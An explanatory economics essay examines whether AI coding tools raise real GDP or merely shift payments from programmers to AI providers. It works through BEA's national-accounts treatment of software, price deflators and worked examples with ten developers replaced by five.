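# Does AI-assisted software engineering raise GDP or only shift costs?

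## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI-assisted software engineering means writing, editing and testing computer code with the help of an AI system, usually a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce more of it). These tools have made code much cheaper to write. The question is whether they also make a country richer. If a company needs fewer programmer-hours for each program, it may make more software, or its programmers may move to other useful work. In either case, the country produces more. But the money that used to pay programmers may instead go to the firms that own the AI models and the computers, without the country producing any more.

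The evidence varies greatly with where one measures. AI now writes much of the code at leading technology firms, and its use in public code has also surged. *The AI coding tool index* (2026) estimates that commits (saved bundles of code changes) marked as coming from Anthropic's tool Claude Code rose from about 130,000 a week to about 4.1 million in the year to August 2026. That count covers only GitHub, the site where developers store and share code.

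The estimated effects of AI tools are smaller at stages closer to the user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that the full set of AI tools raised commits by 180% but finished releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in total use. They had no data on software that companies write for internal use, which the national accounts count, so their result can't settle whether AI tools raise output across the whole economy.

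The headline growth figures don't either. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, ties the upgrade to consumer spending, software investment and the AI build-out. But according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the revision to investment, and the main reason was new data on software prices. So part of the upgrade is a new estimate of how much software each dollar bought.

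Economists who look further ahead are unsure too. In *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) call the productivity gains "uncertain and uneven". The estimates they collect vary fairly widely, with a median of about half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, and cover AI in general, not just coding. Arora (2026), who directs the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, lists AI's effect on productivity among the issues statistical agencies are still grappling with. BEA plans to publish experimental figures this year on the size of the AI economy. Those will measure how much AI production contributes to economic activity, not how much AI helps everybody else produce.

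### Output, prices and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that labour and property in a country produce. US GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025 (BEA, *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, 2026).

Adding up every firm's sales would count many things twice, so statisticians add up value added instead: an industry's output minus the goods and services it buys in and uses up. Suppose a software firm sells $10 million of programs to households and spends $2 million on cloud computing. Its value added is $8 million. If it then cuts $1 million from its developers' pay and spends that on an AI coding subscription, its value added falls to $7 million, and the value added of the AI provider and its suppliers rises by $1 million. The total has not moved. (It has not moved provided that the provider is in the same country. If the subscription comes from abroad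 it is an import, which BEA subtracts, and domestic value added falls.)

Nominal output is measured in current prices, while real output removes price changes so that it tracks quantities and quality. The two can grow at very different rates. In BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% and real GDP at 1.5%, with rising prices accounting for the difference. BEA (2026) later raised the real figure to 2.2%. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, called the deflator, and for software the result depends heavily on that index. If firms spend 10% less on software and software prices fall by 20%, real software investment has risen by 12.5%. If the index misses the fall in prices, the accounts will show a 10% decline instead.

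Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. An economy that makes $10 million of output in 200,000 hours has a labour productivity of $50 an hour.

Output per hour can rise because workers have more or better equipment, or because they get more out of the equipment they have. Economists call the first of these capital deepening and measure it as the growth of capital per hour. What remains, after allowing for labour and capital, is total factor productivity (TFP). In the simplest version of the accounting,

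$g_{Y/H} = \alpha \, g_{K/H} + g_{A}$

where $g_{Y/H}$ is the growth of output per hour, $g_{K/H}$ the growth of capital per hour, $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $g_A$ the growth of TFP. If output per hour grows by 2%, capital per hour by 3%, and capital's share is 0.4, then capital deepening explains 1.2 points and TFP the other 0.8. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is a residual, and errors in measuring output or capital end up in it.

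This split is a bit hard to apply to software because software is itself capital. If AI lets programmers produce more with the same effort, that is TFP growth in software production. If a hospital then buys a better scheduling system because such systems have become cheap, and treats more patients per nurse-hour, the accounts count at least part of the hospital's gain as capital deepening. Measuring the effect of AI coding tools by TFP alone would leave out that part.

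The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. If a country earns $100 and $60 goes to workers, the labour share is 60%. If $1 then moves from a programmer's wages to an AI company's profits, the labour share falls to 59% while national income stays at $100.

### Growth, cost shifting and four outcomes

Genuine growth here means a rise in real GDP, meaning more or better output from the resources the economy has. Cost shifting is a change in who receives the money for making software (workers, owners, computing providers) with no rise in total real output. The two are mutually exclusive for the economy as a whole, but growth can also change who receives the money. For example, an AI tool could double the amount of useful software and send most of the proceeds to its owners.

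A toy economy of 100 people shows how the cases differ. Ten people write software and 90 make everything else. Each person works 2,000 hours a year and produces $100,000 worth of output, so GDP is $10 million and output per hour is $50. AI tools then halve the labour needed for any given program. The table values everything at the old prices and assumes the tools cost almost nothing to run, except in the row with different payees.

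| What happens | People at work | Real GDP | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 100 | $10.0m | $50.00 |
| More software from the same people | 100 | $11.0m | $55.00 |
| Same software; freed people produce something else | 100 | $10.5m | $52.50 |
| Same software at the same total cost; different payees | 100 | $10.0m | $50.00 |
| Same software; freed people stand idle | 95 | $10.0m | $52.63 |
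| Same software; freed people stand idle and spend less | 93 | $9.8m | $52.69 |

When the ten programmers keep their jobs and write twice as much software, GDP rises by 10%. That figure is probably an upper limit, because it is based on pricing the extra programs like the old ones, and buyers presumably commissioned the most valuable programs first. If nobody wants the additional software, most of the gain is illusory, so the flat app usage that Demirer and colleagues found matters.

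GDP also rises when the amount of software stays the same and the five programmers the tools free move to other productive work, such as teaching or designing bridges. The gain then appears outside the software industry, so a study that measured only code would show no extra output.

In a case of pure cost shifting, the $500,000 that used to pay five programmers goes to an AI provider, which spends all of it on building and powering its computers. That work takes five people, so the economy produces the same software and the same amount of everything else in the same number of working hours.

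In this case, though, the buyer's accounts may not show a gain in output. Suppose the provider still charges $500,000 but needs hardly any people or machines to deliver the service. The buyer's total bill is unchanged, but five people are now available for other work. If they find it, GDP rises by 5% and the gain goes to the provider as profit. A company's software budget therefore shows who gets the money but not whether output grows. Output growth depends on the alternative uses of the freed labour and of the resources the AI consumes.

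In the remaining case, the freed workers stay idle. The economy makes the same output with 95 workers, so GDP stays at $10 million while output per hour rises by 5%. GDP does not count the free time of people who would rather be working. People without wages also buy less, and if other firms respond by cutting two jobs and $200,000 of production, GDP falls by 2%. Output per hour is still more than 5% above its starting level, because hours have fallen faster than output. Labour productivity can therefore rise while the economy shrinks, so it has to be read alongside total output and total hours.

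Any real economy will contain a mixture of these. Some firms will commission more software, others will lay people off, and some of those people will spend six months idle before they start producing something else. The mixture can also change over time, so early signs of idleness or cost shifting don't rule out growth later.

### Three generations of tools

The likely outcomes depend partly on what the tools do, which has changed quickly. Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types; the first widely adopted autocomplete tool, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022. Interactive agents (the paper's term is "sync agents") write and edit code alongside the developer in real time, as Claude Code does when it runs on the developer's own machine. Autonomous agents ("async agents") work on a task without oversight until it is finished,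 as OpenAI's Codex does when it runs remotely. Developers have mostly kept using the earlier tools as they adopted each new generation.

Autocomplete increases what a programmer produces in an hour, but a person still has to do the coding. An autonomous agent can produce a whole pull request, a package of changes that a developer proposes to merge into a project, and leave humans only to review it. That makes it much easier for firms to do without some of their programmers, so what those people do next matters more now than it did in 2022. Estimates from the autocomplete years may also be a poor guide to the effects of today's tools.

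### How much money and how many people

US businesses invested about $755 billion in software in 2025, or 2.5% of GDP, based on the average of the four quarterly rates in BEA's *Private fixed investment* (2026). The share was 2.3% in 2023 and 2.4% in 2024, based on the annual figures in BEA's *Private fixed investment* (2025). The total covers packaged, custom, and own-account software. Firms write own-account software for their own use, and BEA values it at what it cost to make.

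Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, gives a higher figure for software, 3.6% of GDP in 2023, up from 1.2% in 2007. It is higher mostly because Fleming divides software in 2017 dollars by GDP in 2017 dollars, and since 2017 software has become cheaper while most other things have become more expensive. For example, the $755 billion of software in 2025 becomes $858 billion at 2017 prices in the inflation-adjusted series from BEA (2026). The ratio also isn't strictly a share, because the components of real GDP in BEA's accounts do not add up to the total. The 2.5% figure is the better guide to how much money is at stake.

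Real software investment grew by about 11% in 2025. That is weak evidence of an effect from AI agents, because the same BEA series shows growth of 15% in 2022, when autocomplete had only just reached the market, and Fleming's average for 2007 to 2023 is 9.3% a year. Software is around 2.5% of GDP, so 11% growth adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to GDP growth, before subtracting any imported software. This direct contribution excludes any improvements that hospitals, banks or factories make by using the software, and that indirect effect could be larger.

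*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, an occupational profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports 1,905,400 jobs in 2025 with median pay of $134,040, and projects 10% more jobs by 2035. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives a wage bill of about $255 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. This rough estimate is likely too low because it omits benefits, the average salary is probably above the median, and many people in other occupations write code. Still, it gives a sense of scale for cost-shifting. If half of that wage bill moved to computing providers and profits and nothing else changed, the labour share of the whole economy would fall by about 0.4 percentage points.

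## Tracing AI coding costs through the national accounts

When a company pays an AI provider instead of a developer, the effect on measured GDP depends on how statisticians classify the resulting software. The US accounts distinguish three kinds. Prepackaged software is a standard product that many customers buy or license, such as a spreadsheet program. An outside firm or freelancer writes custom software to one customer's specifications. Own-account software is what a company develops in-house for its own use, such as a bank's system for checking loan applications.

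GDP counts investment as a final purchase but excludes intermediate inputs, which a firm buys and uses up in making something else. Until 1999, BEA treated most business software as an intermediate input, and counted it as investment only if a manufacturer had built it into equipment. BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* describes how a revision that October reclassified prepackaged, custom and in-house software as investment. Under this treatment, software accounted for 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points of average annual real GDP growth between 1989 and 1998. The revision changed measured GDP without changing how much software had been written, and a similar classification choice now affects AI subscriptions.

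BEA excludes some programming from software investment. It leaves out maintenance and repairs, so a developer who spends a week fixing bugs adds nothing to the total. When a company develops a program to sell copies, BEA counts the development as research and development (R&D) and the copies that other firms buy as software.

Private businesses invested $97.4 billion in own-account software in 2024, up from $93.0 billion the year before, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). That is fairly small next to the roughly $755 billion they invested in all software in 2025. But BEA values in-house R&D in much the same way, so the problems with that method affect more than own-account software.

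### Why in-house software is valued at cost

When a company sells a program, BEA can start from the seller's receipts to value it. The bank's loan system has no price because the bank never sells it, so BEA values such own-account software at the sum of its production costs, according to the technical note to chapter 6 of its methods handbook. These costs are the pay and benefits of the people who write the software, the intermediate inputs they use, and the cost of using the company's buildings and computers, including depreciation.

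BEA has no direct record of most of these costs either. It estimates them by multiplying the number of programmers and systems analysts in each industry by their wages, then counting only the share that goes into new or much improved software. For many years that share was half. BEA had derived a best estimate of 62% from a study of 487 organisations in a 1981 book by Barry Boehm. Its economists lowered this to 50%, a figure they called "plausible-but-arbitrary", partly because they had heard that programmers were spending less of their time on new software than before.

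The procedure is somewhat better now. McCulla, Turner and Mataloni (2023) explain in *Preview of the 2023 Comprehensive Update of the National Economic Accounts* that BEA replaced the single share with a separate one for each occupation, drawing on research that used online job postings. BEA also added web developers, database administrators and several other occupations to the count.

BEA estimates total cost by adding benefits and intermediate inputs to wages, using ratios for both. The ratio of intermediate inputs to pay comes mainly from the Economic Census, conducted every five years. Occupational data aren't yet available for the latest quarters, so BEA extends the series with an index of employment in four industries that hire many computer specialists, such as software publishing.

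Because the accounts value this output at cost, a company that learns to build the same system with half the people and no other new expense will be recorded as investing half as much in software, in current dollars. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that AI makes this problem much worse because it can produce software and other creative work at almost no extra cost to the user. They don't think using market prices would easily solve it, since it is often unclear what the unit of output is or what a comparable product would be.

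The cost rule looks likely to stay. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounts, values AI that a firm buys at its market price and AI that it makes for itself at cost, according to an IMF presentation on the revision. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists mainly changes to price indexes and no change to how BEA values in-house software.

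### BEA's examples

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of BEA, uses three invented cases to show how AI software enters GDP.

In the first example, a telecommunications company pays a software design firm $100 for a customer-service application that includes AI. The design firm buys $20 of inputs such as rent and electricity, so its value added is $80. Its suppliers add the other $20, which brings GDP to $100. The incomes also total $100, with $60 of pay and $40 of gross operating surplus (what is left for the owners after pay, before depreciation).

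In the second case, the telecommunications company builds the application itself, with people and equipment it already has. BEA values the work at $50 of R&D and $50 of own-account software, so GDP is again $100. This time the whole $100 appears as the company's operating surplus, because the developers' wages are already counted in its payroll. Recognising the software as an asset adds to the company's output without adding to its wages, which raises its surplus.

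In the third case, which matters most here, a software design firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, uses it to write a custom program, and sells the program for $100.

| | AI provider | Software design firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| Inputs bought | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Value added | $25 | $75 | $100 |
| Pay | $20 | $55 | $75 |
| Operating surplus | $5 | $20 | $25 |

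If the design firm had bought no inputs, its value added would have been the full $100. With the code generator, $25 of that value added moves to the AI provider, and GDP stays at $100.

GDP stays the same in this example because the program's price is fixed at $100 and the firm makes exactly one, so the result isn't evidence that AI coding tools only shift costs. Highfill and colleagues deliberately leave out any effect on productivity or employment, and they warn against treating $25 as the value of the AI. If the tool made the design firm more efficient, the gain should be in the firm's operating surplus, but nobody could separate it from the rest.

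The table doesn't show the firm's accounts before it adopted the tool. If the firm used to pay its staff $80 and keep $20, the tool replaced $25 of pay with a $25 licence and saved nothing. If it used to pay $95 and keep $5, the tool saved $15, all of which went to the owners. The table is the same in both cases. In the second case, if competitors also adopt the tool and force the price down to $85, the owners are back to $5 and the customer gets the $15. Nominal GDP from the sale then falls to $85, although the program is the same.

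A saving on software for sale can remain in profits for some time before it affects nominal GDP. In-house software has no selling price, so its recorded value falls as soon as its cost does.

Nobody can look up the real counterpart of the $25 either, because the US national accounts have no line item for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) points out. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) adds that the detailed product tables behind GDP mix AI with other things in every relevant category. The 2025 international standard introduces AI as a sub-item of software. That should help with AI that firms hold as an asset, but it won't cover tools they rent by the month and treat as a running cost.

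### Ten developers, then five

Suppose a company employs ten developers at $200,000 each per year, and they spend a year building a system for its own use, with no other inputs. The national accounts record $2.0 million of investment in own-account software. With an AI coding tool, five developers build the same system in a year, and the AI bill is $0.3 million. Recorded investment in current dollars falls to $1.3 million, although the company ends up with the same system.

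To see what happened to total real output, value the system at its old price of $2.0 million both times, and then look at what everybody else is doing. Five developers are now free to produce something different. On the other side, the AI provider needs engineers, electricity and computers, and these could have produced something different too. The change in real output is

$\Delta Y = w - a$

where $w$ is the value of what the freed developers produce in their new work, and $a$ is the value of what the AI provider's resources would otherwise have produced. Assume for now that $a$ equals the AI bill, and that people produce what they are paid.

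| What happens | Software investment, current dollars | Change in nominal GDP | Change in real output, old prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill $0.3m; freed five earn $1.0m elsewhere | $1.3m | none | +$0.7m |
| AI bill $1.0m; freed five earn $1.0m elsewhere | $2.0m | none | none |
| AI bill $0.3m; freed five stay idle | $1.3m | –$1.0m | –$0.3m |

In the first case, the economy gets $1.0 million of new output from the five developers and gives up $0.3 million to run the AI, so real output grows. Nominal GDP doesn't change because the same people and machines are in use at the same pay as before. The entire gain is therefore a lower price for the system.

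With an AI bill of $1.0 million, the tool uses up as much as it saves, so this is a pure cost shift. (The company would have little reason to make the switch at that price, except perhaps to gain experience with the tool.)

If the five stay idle, the company still saves $0.7 million, so its managers may reasonably call the project a success. But the economy has the same system as before and $0.3 million less of other goods and services.

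Nominal software investment is $1.3 million in both the best and worst cases, so a fall in that figure doesn't show which one happened. The cases differ in the work that the five developers find. The economy breaks even if they produce $0.3 million between them, or $60,000 each, which is less than a third of their old pay.

The AI bill may not match the value of the resources the AI uses. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the prices firms pay per token include the provider's markup as well as the cost of computing and memory. If $0.1 million of the $0.3 million bill is markup, the AI uses only $0.2 million of resources, and the gain in the first case rises to $0.8 million. If the provider instead sells below cost to win customers, the AI uses more than $0.3 million of resources, and the gain is smaller. The example also assumes that the new system is as good as the old one. If it breaks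 down more often, $2.0 million is too high a value for it.

The official figures might differ from the table for two further reasons, one of which is the price index. BEA would record the $0.7 million of growth in the first case only if its index for this kind of software fell by 35%. If the index stayed flat, real software investment would appear to drop by $0.7 million and cancel the gain elsewhere.

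The other is BEA's shortcut for intermediate inputs, which it estimates as a ratio to pay. BEA therefore never directly observes the AI bill included in the $1.3 million. If companies everywhere made the same switch, BEA would find that developer pay had halved, reduce its estimate of other inputs in proportion, and arrive at $1.0 million. The error would be larger in the second case, where the true cost is still $2.0 million but BEA would again arrive at $1.0 million. Newer census data on the ratio would eventually correct the error, but that could take several years.

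The quarterly figures may be even less reliable, because BEA extends them using employment in four computer-related industries. Layoffs at software publishers could therefore lower the estimate of the software that hospitals and banks write for themselves, even if they have changed nothing about how they write it.

### When the subscription counts as investment

Highfill and colleagues treat the $25 licence as an intermediate input because it lasts only three months, and BEA's handbook counts software as investment only if its service life is at least a year. An AI tool billed by the token is even more clearly an intermediate input, and the Federal Reserve also calls it one. McCulla and colleagues explain that BEA's industry accounts record cloud computing as a data-processing and hosting service, and a coding agent that runs on the provider's machines is similar to cloud computing.

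The treatment of a two-year, company-wide contract, for example, is less clear. According to the handbook, some businesses book certain software purchases as running costs and others as assets, and BEA treats them all as investment for consistency. BEA also estimates these purchases mainly from sellers' reports, not buyers' books, so the treatment of an AI contract may depend on how the provider classifies its revenue. Coyle and Poquiz complain that existing surveys tend to lump AI purchases with other software services, and that statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy.

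The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the official productivity figures. According to *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond, 2026), BLS captures AI use implicitly through its measure of software capital, since AI often reaches customers as prepackaged or custom software. That seems right for a program with AI built into it, but the measure would exclude a metered subscription that the accounts treat as an intermediate input.

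The choice changes GDP even when nothing else changes. Here is BEA's $25 code generator again, with the $100 program, under either treatment and with a provider at home or abroad:

| AI provider | GDP if the licence is an intermediate input | GDP if the licence is investment |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | $100 | $125 |
| Foreign | $75 | $100 |

If the domestic licence counts as investment, it is a final purchase, and GDP includes its $25 price as well as the $100 program. Once the licence has worn out, subtracting $25 of depreciation brings the total back to $100, so the extra $25 is not growth in any useful sense.

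The same thing happens in the ten-developer example. If the company spends the $0.3 million on a longer-lasting licence and uses it up on this one system, the licence's price enters gross investment twice, first when the company buys it and again as depreciation in the cost of the system. Gross investment is then $1.6 million instead of $1.3 million, even though the developers do the same work.

When companies switch from buying software licences to paying by the token, their spending moves back into the category that held nearly all business software before 1999. This shift alone could make measured software investment weaker than in earlier years, even while companies use more software than ever.

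### When the provider is foreign

If the code generator is imported and counts as an intermediate input, GDP is $75, which is $100 of software investment minus $25 of imports. If the licence counts as investment instead, total investment rises to $125, and subtracting the $25 import leaves GDP at $100, or $75 after depreciation.

Under the simple assumptions, the change in real GDP in the ten-developer example is the same whether the AI provider is foreign or domestic. With a domestic provider, the country gives up $0.3 million of other output to run the AI. With a foreign one, the engineers and electricity stay available for other uses, but BEA subtracts a $0.3 million import. In both cases, real GDP rises by $0.7 million if the five developers find equally productive work and falls by $0.3 million if they stay idle.

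If $0.1 million of the bill is the provider's profit markup, a country with its own provider gains $0.8 million, while a country that imports the service gains $0.7 million because the markup goes abroad. This correction is probably small for the United States, which is home to several of the leading providers, but it matters more for countries that buy nearly all their AI from abroad. Imported chips raise a similar issue for data centres rather than for the companies that write software.

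Coyle and Poquiz point out that it can also be difficult to assign the production of an AI service to one country, because the data centres behind a single system may be in several. The revised international manuals should make the trade a little easier to follow. According to a United Nations chapter on digitalization, they recommend showing computer and information services as a top-level category in the balance of payments.

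### When the software is free

Suppose the company with the ten developers publishes the code of its new system, and other companies start using it. The accounts still record the $1.3 million that the system cost to write, however many companies adopt it. But recorded investment falls by $2.0 million for each company that would otherwise have spent that much building its own system, even though each still gets a working system. The benefit enters GDP only through the other work those companies' developers do instead, or through higher output where the system is used.

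The national accounts record no cost for code written by volunteers, because BEA bases its estimate of in-house software on paid jobs and wages. The estimate does include open-source code that employees write at work, since it uses headcounts and average shares of working time, regardless of who ends up with the code. Coyle and Poquiz group open-source software with search engines and social media, because people get a great deal of value from all three but there is no sale to users for the accounts to record.

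AI tools can also be free. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from around May 2025 showing that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. If the provider in BEA's example gave its code generator away, the design firm would buy no inputs and its value added would be $100. The provider would have no sales, and a $20 loss would offset its $20 of pay, so its value added would be zero. GDP would still be $100, but the accounts would not show that the design firm had used AI.

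## Choosing the price index that turns spending into output

When the company with ten developers starts building its system for $1.3 million instead of $2.0 million, the spending figures alone don't show whether it is getting the same software for less money or 35% less software. Only the deflator distinguishes the two cases in the national accounts, so the choice of price index can determine whether the saving appears as growth.

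Ideally, the index would track the price of software with fixed features and reliability. That is hard even for software sold every day, because next year's version will be different. In-house software has no price, and companies rarely build the same system twice.

### How BEA deflates software

For packaged software, BEA starts with a BLS producer price index that tracks what publishers charge for everything except games. It then adjusts the index for quality changes, according to its handbook. *Information-Processing Equipment and Software in the National Accounts* (Grimm, Moulton and Wasshausen, 2005) reports that this adjustment lowers the index by 3.15% a year, and Fleming (2024) gives almost the same figure.

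The adjustment seems to come from a comparison of two kinds of price index for 1985 to 1993. A matched-model index follows the price of the same product from one period to the next. A hedonic index uses statistics to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, so a program with more features counts as more software. BEA had hedonic estimates only for spreadsheets and word processors, and it used part of the difference between the two kinds of index as its adjustment for other years. An adjustment based on software from that period may or may not suit programs with a built-in AI assistant.

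Custom and own-account software share an index that is a weighted average of the packaged-software index and an input-cost index. The input-cost index tracks the wages of programmers and systems analysts and the cost of the other things they use. In 2003, BEA gave input costs a weight of 75% and packaged software 25%, according to *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021).

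A price index based on wages works well as long as programmers' productivity stays the same. If their pay rises by 5% and they write as much software as before, spending and the index both rise by 5%, and real investment correctly stays flat. But if they write twice as much for the same pay, spending and the index both stay flat, and the accounts include none of the extra software.

### Jorgenson's criticism and BEA's response

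When BEA began counting software as investment in 1999, it deflated own-account software by input costs alone. Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, objected that this implicitly assumed no change in programmers' productivity, even though companies were investing in more hardware and software to help them. The index for custom software was only slightly better, because it gave packaged software a weight of 25%. Jorgenson called those weights arbitrary and described software prices as a "statistical blind spot".

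The blind spot covered most of the market. At a symposium reported in the National Academies' *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S Economy* (2006), Jorgenson put packaged software at only 25 to 30% of the total and said that no price index existed for the rest. (He presumably didn't count BEA's cost-based ones.)

BEA responded in 2003 by bringing packaged-software prices into the own-account index. Those are market prices, so they should fall when publishers learn to write software more cheaply. In July 2018 it added an explicit productivity adjustment, carried back to 1997. The adjustment lowers the growth of the input-cost index by about 1.5 percentage points a year for 1997 to 2006 and by an average of 0.8 points a year from 2007 onwards. After the 2018 changes, the index for custom and own-account software showed a fall of 0.1% a year over 1997 to 2017, instead of the 1.0% annual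 rise BEA had previously published.

BEA derived these adjustments by combining the BLS estimate of TFP for private nonfarm business as a whole with BEA's own research on the hours and costs of custom software projects. BEA officials Strassner and Wasshausen call the result "imprecise and conservative".

The adjustment is also poorly suited to a sudden change in how people write software. TFP for all private business would barely change if only programmers became more productive. Fleming describes the adjustment as a fixed annual average, so a jump in programmers' productivity would not affect the index until BEA changed the number.

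To build a better price index, BEA bought a database of more than 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013. It recorded each project's price and its size in "function points", a standard industry measure of how much a program does. Preliminary indexes from these data fell by about 10% to 25% a year, while the official index rose by about 1%. BEA tested dozens of statistical models but rejected them all because the results were too volatile. The price per function point also varied so much between projects that more functions did not necessarily mean better software. AI tools could make that problem worse by making it easy to add functions that nobody needs.

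### Ten developers under four indexes

In the case with a true gain of $0.7 million, the AI bill is $0.3 million and the five freed developers find equally productive work. I assume here that developers' pay and the price of the AI tool stay constant, and that BEA measures the spending correctly.

An input-cost index then stays flat, so the accounts record no growth. An index that tracks the cost of a finished system falls by the necessary 35%, so the accounts record the full $0.7 million.

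BEA's formula would give nearly the same result as the input-cost index. If pay is constant, a productivity adjustment of 0.8 points would lower the input-cost part by 0.8%. Packaged-software prices fell by 3.6% a year from 2007 to 2017, according to Strassner and Wasshausen. If the weights are still 75 and 25, the combined index falls by 1.5%, and BEA records about $20,000 of the $700,000. Even if packaged software also became 35% cheaper, BEA would record only about $130,000.

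The table adds a fourth index, which tracks only the developer hours needed for each system. This index falls by half because five people now do the work of ten. The right-hand column shows pure cost shifting, where the AI bill is $1.0 million.

| Price index | Recorded growth, AI bill $0.3m (true gain $0.7m) | Recorded growth, AI bill $1.0m (true gain zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Input costs only | none | none |
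| BEA's formula | $0.02m | $0.03m |
| Cost of the finished system | $0.7m | none |
| Developers' hours per system | $1.3m | $2.0m |

The hours-based index is badly wrong in both cases. With an AI bill of $1.0 million, the company still spends $2.0 million, and dividing by 0.5 gives $4.0 million of software, twice what it actually produced. Statisticians would therefore have to add the cost of the AI before using an estimate of how much faster developers work in a deflator.

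The input-cost index is correct in the cost-shifting case only because there is no gain for it to fail to measure. If the five developers stay idle and the AI bill is $0.3 million, the index records a loss of $1.0 million when the true loss is $0.3 million.

Once every company has made the switch and the cost of a system has stopped changing, the input-cost index gives the right growth rate again, but the recorded level of software investment stays too low.

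### Fleming's alternative price

The official price index for all software fell by 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022. Fleming argues that this was too slow, and estimates a different price for software that companies write themselves or commission. The method treats a company's IT department as a producer that buys equipment, software, cloud services and labour, and turns them into working systems for everyone else in the company. Nobody sells those systems, so Fleming calculates a shadow price, which is an estimate of what a unit of this output costs the company:

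$\dot p = \beta_K \dot p_K + \beta_I \dot p_I + \beta_L \dot p_L - \dot z$

Here $\dot p$ is the growth of the shadow price, and $\dot p_K$, $\dot p_I$ and $\dot p_L$ are the growth rates of the prices of capital, purchased services and labour. Each $\beta$ is an input's share of cost, and $\dot z$ is the growth of the department's TFP. To estimate $\dot z$, Fleming assumes that output per developer grew at the same rate in IT departments as in the software industry, where sales figures are available.

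From 2015 to 2021, input prices fell by 4.3% a year and TFP rose by 2.1% a year, so the shadow price fell by 6.4% a year. The official index fell by 2.0% a year. If the official index understated the price decline by 4.4 points a year, real software investment grew by 15.8% a year instead of 11.4%, and real GDP grew by 2.3% instead of 2.2%.

Even a large error in software prices understates GDP growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The direction of the error also varies. From 2007 to 2021, Fleming's shadow price fell by 4.2% a year, while the official index fell by 1.8%. But between 2010 and 2015, the shadow price was almost flat, while the official index fell by 1.7% a year.

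Most of the gap comes from how Fleming treats capital. The official index uses the purchase prices of software, while Fleming uses the annual cost of the services that a company gets from its computers, communications equipment and software. Labour makes up only about 15% of costs in this calculation for 2015 to 2021. But companies use a lot of their hardware to run software rather than write it, so a fall of 6.4% may be too fast for software alone. Fleming also cites Byrne and Corrado, who found that software prices fell by 3.5% to 5.5% a year in different periods from 1994 to 2014. This supports the view that the official index falls too slowly, though by somewhat less than Fleming's estimate implies.

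Fleming's data end in 2021, before autocomplete tools were widely available, so the missing 0.1 points can't be an effect of AI coding. An error of constant size would lower measured growth by the same amount before and after the tools arrived, so the error would have to grow to hide an effect of AI.

Software is about 2.5% of GDP, so a price index that missed a 20% annual fall in all software prices would understate GDP growth by roughly half a percentage point, less the part due to imported software. If the index missed the same fall only for own-account (in-house) software, which is about 0.3% of GDP, the understatement would be about 0.06 points. The price index for in-house software therefore matters a lot when judging a single company's project, but it has little effect on GDP unless the indexes for packaged and custom software are wrong too.

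### Missing quality and inventing it

Suppose a publisher adds an AI assistant to a program and raises the annual subscription from $100 to $120. If the assistant is worth $20 to buyers, the price of a given amount of software hasn't changed and real output per subscription has risen by 20%. A price index that doesn't adjust for the assistant would show 20% inflation and no growth.

Now suppose statisticians value the assistant at $50 because of its impressive test scores, although most buyers never open it. They would treat the new subscription as $150 worth of software sold for $120. The index would fall by 20% and real output would rise by 50%, even though most buyers would be paying more for the same thing.

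Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, suggests treating AI features in established products such as Microsoft Office as quality improvements, which hedonic indexes could capture. BLS already uses hedonic methods for some products, but Corrado notes that official statistics don't yet isolate AI's quality-adjusted contribution to software.

Another problem is that BLS's usual method for software may understate improvements when AI makes them cheaper to develop. Fleming explains that when a new version is very different from the old one, BLS asks the publisher what the improvements cost to develop and divides that by the number of licences sold. Suppose a feature costs $10 per licence to develop, and the publisher raises the price from $100 to $110. BLS would treat the whole increase as better quality. If AI tools let the publisher develop the same feature for $5 per licence, and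 it still charged $110, BLS would count the other $5 as inflation. The accounts would then record only half as much improvement, even though the buyer gets the same feature at the same price.

A price increase may also have nothing to do with quality. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) mentions that computing has been getting more expensive, and software firms that run AI models for their customers may pass some of that increase on. A single rise in a subscription price could therefore combine better software, more expensive computing and a higher profit margin. Statisticians should count only the improvement in the software as real output.

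### Does a 2,000% rise in AI output mean missing GDP?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI production in the United States grew by about 2,300% in each of 2024 and 2025. If that growth were output missing from GDP, every other error in the software deflators would be trivial by comparison.

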